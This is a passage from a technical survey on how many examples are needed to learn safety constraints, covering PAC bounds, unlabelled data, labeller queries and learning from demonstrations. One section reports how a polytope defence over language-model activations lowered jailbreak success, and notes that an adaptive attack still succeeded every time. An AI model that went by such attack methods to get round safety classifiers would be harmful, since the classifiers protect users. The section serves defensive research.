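After 1989 theorists had a lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε on the number of examples needed, and an upper bound of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. The upper bound applied to every consistent learner, which is any learner that outputs a member of the class that fits the whole sample. Theorists took more than 25 years to find out whether the factor ln(1/ε) was necessary.

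Auer and Ortner showed that, for some classes, certain consistent learners cannot avoid the ln(1/ε) factor. For intersection-closed classes, they proved a better bound for the closure, with d ln d in place of d ln(1/ε), but could not remove the ln d factor in general. Darnstädt removed it in 2015, and Hanneke also removed it, using the related argument described above.

Classes without this structure required a different kind of learner. Simon (2015) took a majority vote among several consistent rule sets, each learned from a different part of the data. Two rule sets learned from separate data seldom make the same mistake, so the majority is wrong less often than the individual rule sets. Simon's analysis reduced the logarithm to a function that grows extremely slowly, and Hanneke removed that function too by letting the parts of the data overlap in a carefully designed pattern.

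Later work simplified the method. Hanneke's learner needs about m^0.79 voters, or about 57,000 for a million examples. Larsen proved in 2023 that bagging is also optimal, as Høgsgaard recounts in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025). Bagging is a long-established method in which each voter learns from a random resample of the data. At δ = 0.05, it needs only 316 voters for a million examples. Høgsgaard's own learner reduces the work further in some cases, because each voter learns from 550d examples.

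The simplest candidate splits the data into three equal parts, learns one rule set from each and takes the majority. In *Majority-of-Three*, Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved that its average error is optimal up to a constant. Their error bound for a given failure probability has a very small extra factor, the logarithm of a logarithm, which they conjectured could also be removed. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) claims in its title to confirm the conjecture. It includes a prompt, dated June 2026, asking the language model GPT-5.5 Pro for a complete proof.

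None of these votes improves on the tightest box around all the examples. The tightest box around a third of the examples lies inside that box, so the large box also allows any case that two of the three small boxes allow. Since the large box already makes no false-safe errors, voting can only forbid more safe cases.

### Counting the examples that fix the answer

At most eight examples, those with the highest and lowest values of each quantity, set all the limits of the tightest box. Deleting the rest of the sample would leave the box unchanged. Littlestone and Warmuth called this property sample compression in a 1986 manuscript and showed that it leads to a guarantee without using the VC dimension.

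The examples at any eight fixed positions in the sample, such as the first eight, define a box, and the other m − 8 examples test it independently. If the box forbids more than a share ε of safe cases, it allows all of them with probability at most (1−ε)^(m−8). There are C(m,8) ways to choose the positions, so the probability of failure is at most C(m,8)(1−ε)^(m−8). This is the finite-class bound with choices of eight examples in place of members of the class, and it gives 6,202 examples.

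Berger (2025), in *Improved Compression-Based PAC Bounds for General Scenario Decision Making*, reduces this number by using the symmetry of the sample. Take a subsample of n examples that includes the chosen eight. All groups of eight in the subsample are equally likely to be the one that fixes its box, so the chosen group does so with probability 1/C(n,8). The remaining m − n examples still have to pass the test. The failure chance is therefore at most

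C(m,8)(1−ε)^(m−n) / C(n,8)

for any n from 8 to m, and one may use the n that makes it smallest. The 1986 bound is the case n = 8. With n = 799, the formula gives 1,700 examples for the box.

Berger compares his bound with three others. At a sample size of 500 and a failure chance of 5%, it is very close to the binomial formula for all the compression sizes he plots. The binomial formula is still better for the box, where it gives 1,312 examples. Outside convex programs, however, the binomial formula requires that only one smallest group of examples determines the answer. This condition, called non-degeneracy, excludes discrete data, and nobody can check it when the source of the data is unknown. Berger's bound does not need it. For the prohibition list, where one example for each deleted prohibition is enough to reproduce the result, his formula gives about 3,300 examples, compared with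 only 1,686 from the finite-class bound.

Once the data are in, one can count the examples that determine the answer, and their number may be well below its maximum. Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, prove a bound that depends on this count, k, and on the sample size N, again without assuming non-degeneracy. As N grows, the bound approaches k/N. The bound is looser because it has to hold for every possible k at once. If all eight positions are in use, it takes 1,875 examples to reach 1%.

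For the four-quantity box, the gain is small. With 1,875 examples, the scenario bound guarantees 0.70% in advance. Campi and Garatti's bound gives 0.75% if five examples determine the box, 0.66% if four do and 0.47% if two do. The gain is larger when there are many limits but the quantities move together. For the machine with 40 quantities, 1,875 examples guarantee only about 5% in advance, but this improves to 1% if eight examples determine all 80 limits. The engineer must choose the sample size beforehand, because stopping as soon as the number of examples that determine the limits looks low enough invalidates the stated failure chance.

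*PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) shows that a finite VC dimension or a compression scheme is sufficient for a scenario guarantee, but that a problem can have a guarantee without either. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to choose a whole number that will rarely come up in future draws, and the method adds one to the sum of all the numbers drawn so far. No fixed number of these draws is enough to reproduce the answer. The method still works because any number that comes up often has probably already been drawn, and the answer is larger than every number drawn.

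### Common mistakes

All these bounds assume independent examples, but logged readings are rarely independent. A machine that records its state every second produces 1,312 readings in 22 minutes, perhaps all under the same load and in the same weather. If the readings come in runs of ten that are nearly identical, they amount to about 131 independent examples, and the guarantee weakens from 1% of safe cases to nearly 10%. Counting each run as one example, or keeping only one reading from each, corrects for this. The quantities within a single reading can depend on each other in any way without affecting the bounds.

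A second mistake is to choose the hypothesis class after looking at the data. Suppose an engineer has records of 40 quantities and places limits on the four whose readings look tidiest. There are 91,390 ways to choose four quantities out of 40, so the engineer could pick a box that fits the sample by luck. Dividing δ by 91,390 corrects for this and raises the number of examples the scenario bound requires from 1,312 to just under 3,000. The correction covers only false-unsafe errors. If the machine also has a true limit on one of the other 36 quantities, the learned box allows cases that break it. Limiting all 40 quantities takes about 9,500 examples, but the box then makes no false-safe errors, whichever quantities have true limits.

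In these calculations, ε is the share of safe cases that the box forbids. People also misread it as a share of all cases, or as the share of stops that are unnecessary. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 cases are unsafe. A box that just meets the 1% tolerance stops all 100 of them, along with 999 safe ones, so more than 90% of its stops are false alarms. Reducing false alarms to about half of all stops would require a tolerance of 0.1%, which takes 13,146 examples.

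## What to collect when safe examples are not enough

Unlike the box, a straight boundary of unknown slope cannot be learned from any number of safe examples alone. For a class of constraints like this, one must either narrow the class or collect other data, such as unsafe examples, unlabelled cases from the stream where the rules will apply or from a similar stream, or a labeller's answers to questions.

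### Unsafe examples

Every class of finite VC dimension can be learned from random, correctly labelled safe and unsafe cases. For the straight boundary in the plane, about 14,600 labelled cases are enough under the general VC bound to misclassify at most 1% of all cases (ε = 0.01) with at least 95% probability (δ = 0.05).

That number is misleading when unsafe cases are rare. If one case in 1,000 is unsafe, the learner's overall error must be no more than 0.001% to ensure that it allows at most 1% of the unsafe cases, and the bound rises to 25 million random cases. Sampling safe and unsafe cases separately, as in Kearns and colleagues' model, requires far fewer examples. About 15,000 of each are enough to limit the error to 1% on each kind. Somebody still has to find or stage the 15,000 unsafe cases, and they must resemble the ones that will occur in use.

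Unsafe examples can also show that the hypothesis class is wrong, which safe examples often cannot. An unsafe message that breaks none of the 20 candidate prohibitions proves that the list is incomplete. An unsafe reading surrounded by safe ones proves that no straight boundary is correct. But if nobody collected a certain kind of unsafe case, the rules may fit every example and still allow that kind.

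### A polytope inside a language model

Language models turn text into long lists of numbers called activations. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) looked for safety constraints in these activations. Their Safety Polytope method passes the activations through a learned encoder that outputs 16,384 features, and treats a text as safe if several weighted sums of the features all stay below their limits. Each limit sets a flat boundary, and the safe set is the region on the allowed side of every boundary. This region is a polytope, and its flat sides are called facets. Training pushes each safe example inside every facet and each unsafe example outside at least one.

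With only safe examples, the cautious choice would be to treat their convex hull as the safe region. The running time of a standard hull algorithm grows as the number of examples raised to half the dimension. Two of the three models tested have 4,096 activations at each layer, so the exponent would be 2,048. Chen and colleagues therefore used both safe and unsafe examples and treated the task as classification.

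A single half-space in n dimensions has a VC dimension of n + 1. A standard bound limits the VC dimension of an intersection of k half-spaces to 2(n+1)k log₂(3k). In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained 50 facets on BeaverTails, a dataset of about 330,000 sentences labelled safe or unsafe. With n = 16,384 and k = 50, the VC dimension is at most 11.8 million. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the general VC bound gives 49 billion examples, about 150,000 times the number of labels in the dataset. Raising ε to 0.18 still gives 1.8 billion. These figures assume the encoder is fixed in advance, but the method learns it from the same labels, so the real class is richer.

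The comparison does not prove that 330,000 labels are too few, because the upper bound has to hold for the worst source of cases and is loose even there. The lower bound of (d−1)/(32ε), applied to a single half-space in 16,384 dimensions, gives 51,200 examples. The theory therefore leaves a gap between about fifty thousand and fifty billion examples, and a held-out test is more informative for a class this rich.

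An argument based on margins gives a bound that does not depend on the number of features. If a wide empty gap separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones, the learner has fewer boundaries to choose between. Chen and colleagues quote a result in which the fat-shattering dimension, the relevant measure of richness, grows as t ln t/γ² for t facets and a gap of width γ. But the theorem that turns this dimension into a sample size has such large constants that it gives more than four billion examples at the same ε and δ, even for a dimension of one. The argument also assumes a restricted type of encoder, perfect separation by a polytope, and an algorithm that can find the solution. Chen and colleagues describe such assumptions as hard to verify in practice.

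On the BeaverTails test set, the polytopes classified 80% to 82% of the pooled sentences correctly, depending on the language model. A single facet classified 80% to 81% correctly, and a neural network of similar size reached 83% to 84%. The shape of the boundary therefore made little difference to accuracy on the pooled data.

The method did better at blocking attacks, which are prompts written to make a model produce harmful text. When the activations leave the polytope, the method moves them slightly back towards it before the model produces its next word. Chen and colleagues trained the polytopes on three kinds of attack for each model and tested them on nine.

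| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Score on general knowledge test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 45.8%, 45.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 63.4%, 63.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 52.7%, 52.7% |

The Qwen2 average combines very different results. Eight of the attacks succeeded less than 1.5% of the time after the change, but an adaptive attack not used in training succeeded every time, both before and after. The steered Ministral model produced incoherent text under many attacks, which lowers attack success without making the model useful.

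Another test revealed false-unsafe errors. When the same polytope made Ministral refuse instead of steering it, the model's score on the general knowledge test fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. The polytope had classified about 91% of its attack test data correctly, but that figure did not measure how often it would reject ordinary exam questions. The number of training examples also overstates the amount of independent data, because every token (a word or piece of a word) received the label of the whole output, and the many examples from one long answer were far from independent.

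Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, examined how many facets such a polytope needs. They first trained the encoder to reconstruct activations from a few active features, which requires no safety labels. They then fitted a separate polytope to each category of harm, using clusters of unsafe examples to set the facets' starting positions. They report that two facets worked best in 12 of 14 categories on the newer model Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy on its instruction-tuned version ranged from 94.9% for misinformation to 99.0% for drugs.

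Reducing the facets from 50 to two lowers the bound on the VC dimension by a factor of 70, to about 169,000. That bound still implies about 700 million examples, because the number of features is the same. Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the newer model. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, two facets with the new encoder scored 83.3% in the child-abuse category, while five facets with random starting positions scored 93.1%. Uehara and colleagues tested classification only on BeaverTails and ran no attacks.

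### Unlabelled cases from the same source

A company may have a file of approved messages and a much larger log of messages that nobody has labelled. The log contains safe and unsafe messages in their natural proportions. Learning from these two samples is called positive-and-unlabelled learning.

In the realizable case, where the true constraint set is one of the candidates, the learner can simply pick the candidate that allows the fewest unlabelled cases while still allowing every safe example. Suppose 90% of all cases are safe, and there are enough safe examples to ensure that every candidate consistent with them forbids at most 1% of safe cases. The chosen set then allows safe cases amounting to at least 89.1% of all cases. It allows at most about 90% of cases in total, because the true set allows 90% and the learner could have picked that instead. The unsafe cases it allows are therefore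 at most about 0.9% of all cases, but that could be 9% of the unsafe ones.

Unlabelled cases also solve the problem in the circle example, where one unseen unsafe case made up half of the cases the machine would encounter. That case would make up about half of the unlabelled sample but never appear among the safe examples, so the learner would draw a line separating it from them.

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, worked out how many safe examples and unlabelled cases are needed. If the problem is realizable and the safe examples are drawn at random from all safe cases, a number of order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough for each, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the allowed error as a share of all cases. This upper bound goes back to Liu and colleagues (2002). Mansouri and Ben-David added a nearly matching lower bound on the number of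 safe examples, of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, which holds however many unlabelled cases are available.

Their lower bound on the number of unlabelled cases replaces d with the claw number. This is the largest h for which there are groups of cases of every size from h upwards where, whichever h cases are chosen, the class can forbid those and allow the rest. The straight boundary in the plane has a claw number of one. If points lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the others, but every large group of points contains a pair that no line can separate from the rest. The claw number is zero exactly when safe examples alone are enough. It is never larger than the VC dimension and can be much smaller, so this lower bound may be well below the upper bound.

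Mansouri and Ben-David prove that, when no constraint set in the class is perfect, both samples must contain at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples for the error to be within ε of the best in the class. The proof assumes that the safe examples are random and that the learner is told that exactly half of all cases are safe. At ε = 0.01, replacing 1/ε with 1/ε² makes the bound 100 times as large, ignoring constant factors.

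More data cannot make up for not knowing the share of safe cases. Suppose the stream is one message, repeated, and the labeller approves it either 90% or 10% of the time. The safe examples are identical in both situations. Whether a learner allows or forbids the message, it is wrong 90% of the time in one of them, while the best rule is wrong 10% of the time. In general, if α is the share of safe cases, no learner can guarantee an error below max(α, 1−α)/min(α, 1−α) times the error of the best rule in the class.

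Mansouri and Ben-David give a learner that comes arbitrarily close to this limit, but the limit is of little use for safety data. If 99% of cases are safe and the best constraint set errs on 0.5% of all cases, the limit guarantees only that the error is at most 49.5%, while rules that allow everything err on just 1% of cases.

Approved examples are seldom a random sample of safe cases. One department may send most of its messages for approval while another sends hardly any. If every relevant group of safe cases still appears among the examples at no less than a fraction r of its true frequency, the number of safe examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/r, and a lower bound shows that this increase is unavoidable. When r is one half, the learner needs about twice as many examples as it would with a random sample.

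Learning can require many more examples when the safe examples include cases absent from the stream. Mansouri and Ben-David describe a class of VC dimension one for which the combined size of the two samples must grow with the square root of the number of possible cases. With a trillion possible cases, about 757,000 examples would be too few at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

Biased approvals or an imperfect class may not show up in the two samples. A labeller can find either problem by checking a few hundred random cases from the log, both allowed and forbidden. If many of the forbidden cases are safe, the approved examples probably missed part of the safe set.

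### Cases from a similar source

Unlabelled cases sometimes come from the wrong population. In the search for genes that cause disease, an example that Lee and colleagues discuss, the confirmed genes come from specialised studies, while the unlabelled ones may come from a catalogue of all known genes. Their model of learning therefore asks only that the reference source D, which supplies the unlabelled cases, be similar to the real source D*. There must be known constants σ, above 0 and at most 1, and q, at least 1, such that every set S of cases satisfies

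D*(S) ≤ (1/σ) × D(S)^(1/q).

Under this condition, cases that are rare in the reference source cannot be common in the real stream. If the reference source is an equal mixture of the real stream and irrelevant material, the condition holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1, because no group of cases is more than twice as common in the real stream as in the reference source. A larger q weakens the condition. With σ = 1/2 and q = 2, a group that makes up 0.01% of the reference source can be up to 2% of the real stream.

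For any class of finite VC dimension, on the order of (VC + ln(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q) safe examples and as many reference cases are then enough, apart from logarithmic factors. For the straight boundary at ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and σ = 1/2, this is about 240,000 for q = 1 and almost ten billion for q = 2. For q = 1, Lee and colleagues prove that the dependence on the tolerance can improve from 1/ε² to 1/ε if the reference source also satisfies a condition in the opposite direction. They leave open whether it can improve without further assumptions.

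The method that worked for unlabelled cases from the right source can fail when the source also contains irrelevant cases, which never occur in use. Suppose half the cases in the reference source are real and half are irrelevant, and two lines both allow every safe example. The true line forbids the unsafe cases, which make up 5% of the source. The other line allows all the unsafe cases and forbids irrelevant cases that make up 20%. The learner picks the second line because it allows fewer reference cases, so the learned rules allow every unsafe case in use. Fitting a line that separates the safe examples from the reference cases with the fewest mistakes fails for the same reason.

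Lee and colleagues repeat the selection over several rounds. In each round, the learner finds a constraint set that allows nearly all the safe examples and as few of the remaining reference cases as possible. It then deletes the reference cases that this set forbids and starts the next round. Once the irrelevant cases are gone, a later round has to exclude the unsafe ones. The final rules allow a case only if the set from every round allows it.

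Let τ be the share of the reference source made up of unsafe cases that are still allowed. The true set would remove this share and is a candidate in every round, so the chosen set removes at least about as much. This can happen at most 1/τ times before nothing is left to remove, so the process ends. Once τ falls to (εσ)^q, the smoothness condition guarantees that the same unsafe cases make up at most ε of the real stream. Each round may also forbid a few safe cases, so the learner must fit the safe examples more closely than it would for a single round.

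The result is an overlap of several constraint sets and usually lies outside the original class. Lee and colleagues show that a proper learner, which must return a constraint set from the original class, cannot succeed in general in this model. The method therefore cannot be used with a template that permits only one constraint of the original type.

The smoothness condition allows extra material in the reference source but not gaps. If a new product creates a kind of unsafe message that is missing from the archive, the learner can't find it in either the safe examples or the archive. A small sample from the real stream can expose the gap if it contains cases unlike anything in the archive. If one of several archives is known to be suitable, but not which one, the learner can run the procedure on each and allow only the cases that every result allows.

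### Questions to a labeller

A learner that can ask a labeller questions may need far fewer labelled examples. Suppose a straight path runs from a safe setting of a machine to an unsafe one and crosses the boundary once. The learner asks whether the midpoint is safe, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. Twenty questions locate the boundary to within about a millionth of the path's length.

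Valiant's original learner can ask whether an example it chooses is safe, and it must avoid every false-safe error. Hanneke and colleagues showed that more kinds of constraints can be learned this way than from safe examples alone, but fewer than from examples with both labels. A straight boundary, for example, can be learned this way but not from safe examples alone. In a fixed number of dimensions, their learner for straight boundaries needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε safe examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a number of questions that grows only with a power of ln(1/(εδ)).

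Questions cannot replace labelled examples of both kinds, as the company with at most one unacceptable letter in a million shows. With both labels, about 1,700 random examples were enough. But a learner that must never allow an unsafe letter gains almost nothing from questions, because each answer of "safe" clears only the letter it asked about. After 1,700 safe examples and 1,000 questions, at least 997,300 letters remain uncleared. The same problem arises with a single forbidden band of speeds that can have any width, because a narrow band can lie between the speeds the learner has asked about.

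For cases described by yes-or-no attributes, Hanneke and colleagues found the exact condition for learning to succeed. For any set of safe examples, there must be a series of questions whose answers leave only constraint sets that allow all those examples. Each question may depend on the previous answers, but the number of questions must grow no faster than a power of the number of attributes. Half-spaces over yes-or-no attributes fail this condition, even though half-spaces over continuous quantities are learnable. One likely reason is that yes-or-no attributes leave no intermediate cases to ask about.

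Invented cases can also be hard to judge, since a labeller may not be able to tell whether an artificial camera image shows a safe situation. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) therefore limits label requests to situations the learner has already encountered. Its algorithm, SABRE, is for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that must not roll down the stairs, even during training.

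SABRE keeps track of every constraint set consistent with a human's labels so far. A situation belongs to the region of disagreement if at least one action there is safe under some of these sets and unsafe under others. The robot follows only plans that are safe under all the remaining sets, or a fallback plan known in advance to be safe, such as staying still. During exploration, it is rewarded for reaching the region of disagreement. Between runs, the human labels actions there, which rules out some of the constraint sets and permits new plans.

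Bennett and colleagues contrast this with a robot that pursues its ordinary task and asks whenever it is unsure. That robot may rarely visit the situations it is unsure about, so there is no guarantee of how quickly its uncertainty shrinks or how many questions it will ask. Under their assumptions, SABRE never takes an unsafe action in training and, with high probability, ends with a nearly optimal safe plan. It asks a polynomial number of questions, of a lower order than the number of training runs.

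For a simpler example, suppose a machine has one unknown upper limit on pressure, and an engineer has 300 random unlabelled readings from safe operation and unsafe tests combined. After sorting them by pressure, the engineer can find the highest safe reading by labelling at most nine of them, and this settles the labels of all 300. Setting the limit at that reading misclassifies at most 1% of all cases, with 95% confidence, and never classifies an unsafe case as safe.

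SABRE assumes that the true constraint set is in its class, and its method of choosing questions can hide the error when this assumption is false. If the class contains only subsets of the 20 listed prohibitions, every candidate allows a message that breaks only a 21st, unlisted prohibition. Because the candidates agree, SABRE never queries the labeller about that message. Including a few randomly chosen cases on which all the candidates agree could reveal such an error.

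### Comparing the options

In the table, d is the VC dimension, and the sample sizes leave out constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Added information | What becomes learnable | Order of the sample size | Main assumption | How a false assumption shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe examples | Every class of finite VC dimension | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε labelled cases | Unsafe examples resemble those met in use | No rule fits both labels if the class is wrong; a missing kind of unsafe case shows only in use |
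| Unlabelled cases from the same source | Every class of finite VC dimension, if realizable | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε in each sample | Safe examples represent all safe cases | A labeller finds many safe cases among those forbidden |
| Unlabelled cases from a similar source | Every class of finite VC dimension, if realizable | (d + ln(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q) in each sample | Nothing common in use is very rare in the reference source | The real stream contains cases unlike any in the reference source |
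| Answers to questions, with no false-safe errors | Some further classes, including straight boundaries | For a straight boundary in the plane, ln(1/δ)/ε safe examples and a power of ln(1/(εδ)) questions | The true rules are in the class and the answers are correct | No rule fits the answers, or a random check finds an error that all candidates share |

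## Learning constraints from demonstrations of safe behaviour

A demonstration is a record of somebody carrying out a whole task safely, such as driving across a junction. Demonstrations are often the only evidence of rules that nobody has written down. The sample sizes for separate cases do not apply directly to demonstrations.

The steps of a demonstration, like logged readings, are not independent, so a drive of 1,000 steps counts as one example. More drives by the same person show that person's habits more precisely, but reveal little about how other safe drivers behave.

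A demonstrator's route depends on their goal as well as on the safety constraints. A driver who turns left at a junction may have done so because the road on the right is closed or because it leads the wrong way, and the record looks the same in both cases. A learner that assumes nothing about the shape of the rules will forbid the road either way. To distinguish the two cases, it needs an assumption about why the demonstrator chose the route.

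### Cheaper routes not taken

One such assumption is that the demonstrator took the best safe route by some measure, such as distance. Any better route to the same destination must then break a rule, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) used this idea to derive unsafe examples from safe demonstrations. The method requires the demonstrator's measure, the start and destination, and a description of how the vehicle can move. It samples better routes that the vehicle could physically follow, then looks for constraint sets that allow every demonstrated route and block every better one.

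They illustrated the gain on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Each cell is either allowed or forbidden, so there are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible constraint sets at the start.

| Demonstrations | Sets left, safe routes only | Sets left, with inferred unsafe routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The number in the middle column halves with each newly visited cell. Since 256 is 2^8, the four demonstrations visited 17 cells and left eight unvisited. The lower-cost routes prove that six of those eight are forbidden, and that at least one of the other two is. That leaves three possibilities, which no further demonstration could distinguish because no lower-cost route passes through just one of the two cells.

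With the inferred routes, six cells move from "unknown" to "certainly forbidden", but the most cautious rules do not become more permissive. Forbidding all eight unvisited cells is consistent with the data before and after the inference, so the closure is still the 17 visited cells. A safe unvisited cell stays unknown if no better route runs through it.

A route that scores better than the demonstrated one proves only that at least one of its cells is forbidden. If it crosses ten unvisited cells, it rules out only one in 1,024 possible constraint sets. Chou and colleagues therefore also vary short pieces of a demonstration and keep the rest fixed. If the better route differs from the safe one by a single cell, that cell must be forbidden, which rules out half of the possible sets.

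Even so, the method can prove that places are forbidden only near the edge of a forbidden area. To prove that a place is forbidden, it needs a lower-cost route that passes through that place and is safe everywhere else. Such a route can spend only one step inside the area, so it never reaches places more than one step's length from the edge. What the method can prove also depends on the choice of cost. If the cost is distance, a straight stretch of a demonstration proves nothing, because no route between its ends is shorter.

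Real demonstrators are not perfectly efficient. If a demonstrated route of 110 metres may be up to 10% longer than the best safe route, only routes shorter than 100 metres are certain to be unsafe. For human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated routes below 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, they used a probability of being unsafe that fell from one to zero.

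If the demonstrator was less efficient than assumed, or was minimising something else, the method marks safe places as forbidden. On an unrestricted grid, this causes only false-unsafe errors. With a narrower hypothesis class, it can also cause false-safe errors. For example, a learner that assumes there is exactly one obstacle will put it in the wrong place and mark the real obstacle's location as safe.

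### Average behaviour and its convex hull

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), a method that removes the need to know what each demonstrator wanted. For example, some drivers may want to turn left and others right, some quickly and others gently, as long as they all obey the same limits.

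Each example in CoCoRL is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. Known features describe each step, such as whether the car in a driving task is speeding or too close to another. The method adds up each feature over a run, weighting its value t steps into the run by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one. The averages of these totals over many runs summarise the policy. A constraint is an upper limit on some weighted sum of these averages, and the weights and the limit are both unknown.

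CoCoRL computes this summary for each demonstrator and takes the convex hull of the results as the safe set. A standard algorithm then looks for the policy inside the hull that earns the most reward on the new task.

The hull is safe because mixing safe policies gives another safe policy. Suppose one driver speeds in 10% of steps and follows too closely in 2%, while another speeds in 4% and follows too closely in 16%. A car that copies either driver with equal probability on each trip will, on average, speed in 7% of steps and follow too closely in 9%. If both drivers stay within a limit on a weighted sum of these rates, their average does too. The hull is the closure for constraints of this kind, and Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe.

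The features must be able to express the constraint. Suppose some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and the only feature is the car's sideways position. A car that drives straight into the obstacle has an average position between the two groups, so it lies inside the hull. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the constraint is a weighted sum of the features, because hitting the obstacle is not a weighted sum of sideways positions. Adding a feature that records collisions fixes the problem.

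A limit on average cost is also weaker than a requirement that every run be safe. In Lindner and colleagues' driving test, the true constraints allow collisions in up to 5% of steps and driving off the road in up to 10%. A policy with a cost of 0 on 99 runs and 5 on the hundredth has the same average cost as a policy with a cost of 0.05 on every run. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call such limits soft. A hard constraint sets the limit at the lowest possible cost, usually zero. Because costs cannot be negative, an average of zero means that practically every run has zero cost, so CoCoRL's guarantee then covers single runs as well.

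In learning from demonstrations, penalties cannot replace limits. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that the demonstrator is assumed to maximise. Lindner and colleagues give an example with two actions, each allowed at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose between them with a fair coin. A reward that explains this policy must value both actions equally, but then always taking the first action scores just as well, even though it breaks a limit. A single penalty may also fail to explain two demonstrators. If, before the penalty, one is indifferent between the actions and the other prefers the second, no shared penalty can make both indifferent.

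### The number of demonstrators

CoCoRL's limits are straight boundaries of unknown slope, so without further assumptions the hull of the demonstrations may stay too small to be useful. To show that the hull grows large enough, Lindner and colleagues assume that each demonstrator is exactly optimal for a reward that is a weighted sum of the same features. The best safe policy for such a reward lies at a corner of the true safe set, unless several policies tie. There are finitely many corners, so the demonstrations eventually include every corner that matters.

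They also assume that new tasks come from the same source as the demonstrators' tasks. If f is the number of corners, then

k ≥ ln(δ/f) / ln(1 − δ/f)

demonstrators are enough for the hull to contain a best safe policy for the new task with probability at least 1 − δ. This δ covers the luck of the demonstrations and the draw of the new task together, so it combines a tolerance and a failure chance in one number.

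A new task loses reward only if its best corner has not appeared among the k demonstrations. If a corner is the best one with probability p, the chance that it is needed and missing is p(1−p)^k. The proof bounds each of these f terms by δ/f. Corners with p below δ/f satisfy this bound automatically. For the others, p(1−p)^k is at most (1−δ/f)^k, so the bound holds if (1−δ/f)^k is at most δ/f, which gives the formula.

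Dropping that factor requires many more demonstrators. The largest possible value of p(1−p)^k is below 1/(ek), where e is about 2.718, so the sum of the terms is below f/(ek), and f/(eδ) demonstrators are enough to keep it below δ. The tolerance ε and the failure probability δ can also be set separately. There are 2^f possible groups of corners, and the probability that k demonstrations all miss a given group of total probability above ε is at most (1−ε)^k. The finite-class calculation then gives (f ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε demonstrators, where ε is a share of new tasks.

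| Corners | Published bound, δ = 0.05 | Same guarantee, factor p kept | At most 1% of new tasks lose reward, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,843 | 118 | 1,409 |
| 1,000 | 198,065 | 7,358 | 69,615 |

A box with four quantities has 16 corners, and each further quantity doubles the number. A box with 40 quantities has about a trillion corners, so even the improved formula f/(eδ) gives eight trillion demonstrators. The hull needs this many because the slopes of the limits are treated as unknown. An engineer who knows that each limit concerns a single feature can instead use the tightest box around the averages. About 9,500 demonstrators then give the guarantee in the last column for all 40 quantities.

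Optimal demonstrators also reveal some forbidden behaviour, even when their preferences are unknown. Suppose speed is the only feature, one driver averages 20 and another 30, and neither is indifferent to speed. The second driver could have driven at 20 but chose 30, so this driver prefers higher speeds, and a policy that averages 35 must be forbidden. Lindner and colleagues extend this argument to any number of features. Policies outside the hull are then either certainly unsafe or of unknown safety.

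Their bound for imperfect demonstrators is much less useful. It assumes that a demonstrator chooses a safe policy at random but favours those with higher reward, more strongly as a parameter β rises. The formula replaces δ/f in the denominator with e^(−βd/(1−γ)), where d is the number of features. With four features, 16 corners, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, it requires more than 10^18 demonstrators. The required number increases with β, although better demonstrators should be more informative. The proof gives every safe policy a probability of at least e^(−βd/(1−γ)), which is impossible if there are infinitely many safe policies.

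### The number of runs per demonstrator

We can only estimate a demonstrator's true averages from recorded behaviour, and these estimates can cause false-safe errors. For example, a driver who crashes once in 100 trips may have no crashes in the ten trips on file, in which case the hull contains a point that looks safer than the driver is.

For n limits and k demonstrators, Lindner and colleagues state that no policy in the estimated hull exceeds a limit by more than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each demonstrator supplies more than

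d ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ))

runs. Here ε is an amount of discounted cost. The proof misapplies McDiarmid's inequality, which requires the sum of the squares of the largest changes that single runs can make to the average. The proof uses the largest change from one run without squaring it or adding up the runs. If the cost of each step is between zero and one, Hoeffding's inequality gives a correct count of ln(nk/δ)/(2ε²(1−γ)²). The published count is too low whenever d is smaller than 1/(1−γ).

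With four features, four limits, 200 demonstrators, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the largest possible discounted cost is 10. For ε = 0.1, which is 1% of that maximum, the published formula gives 19,361 runs per demonstrator and the corrected one gives 48,402. Under the corrected formula, the 200 demonstrators would need to supply about 9.7 million runs in total. A simulator can produce that many, but a dataset with a few trips per driver is far too small.

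One can restore exact safety with high probability by putting a confidence region around each average and allowing only what lies in the hull for every choice of points from these regions. This smaller hull is empty if the regions are too large, and computing it takes a lot of time when there are many features. Alternatively, one can assume that each recorded run is safe, which is a stronger assumption than that the driver is safe on average.

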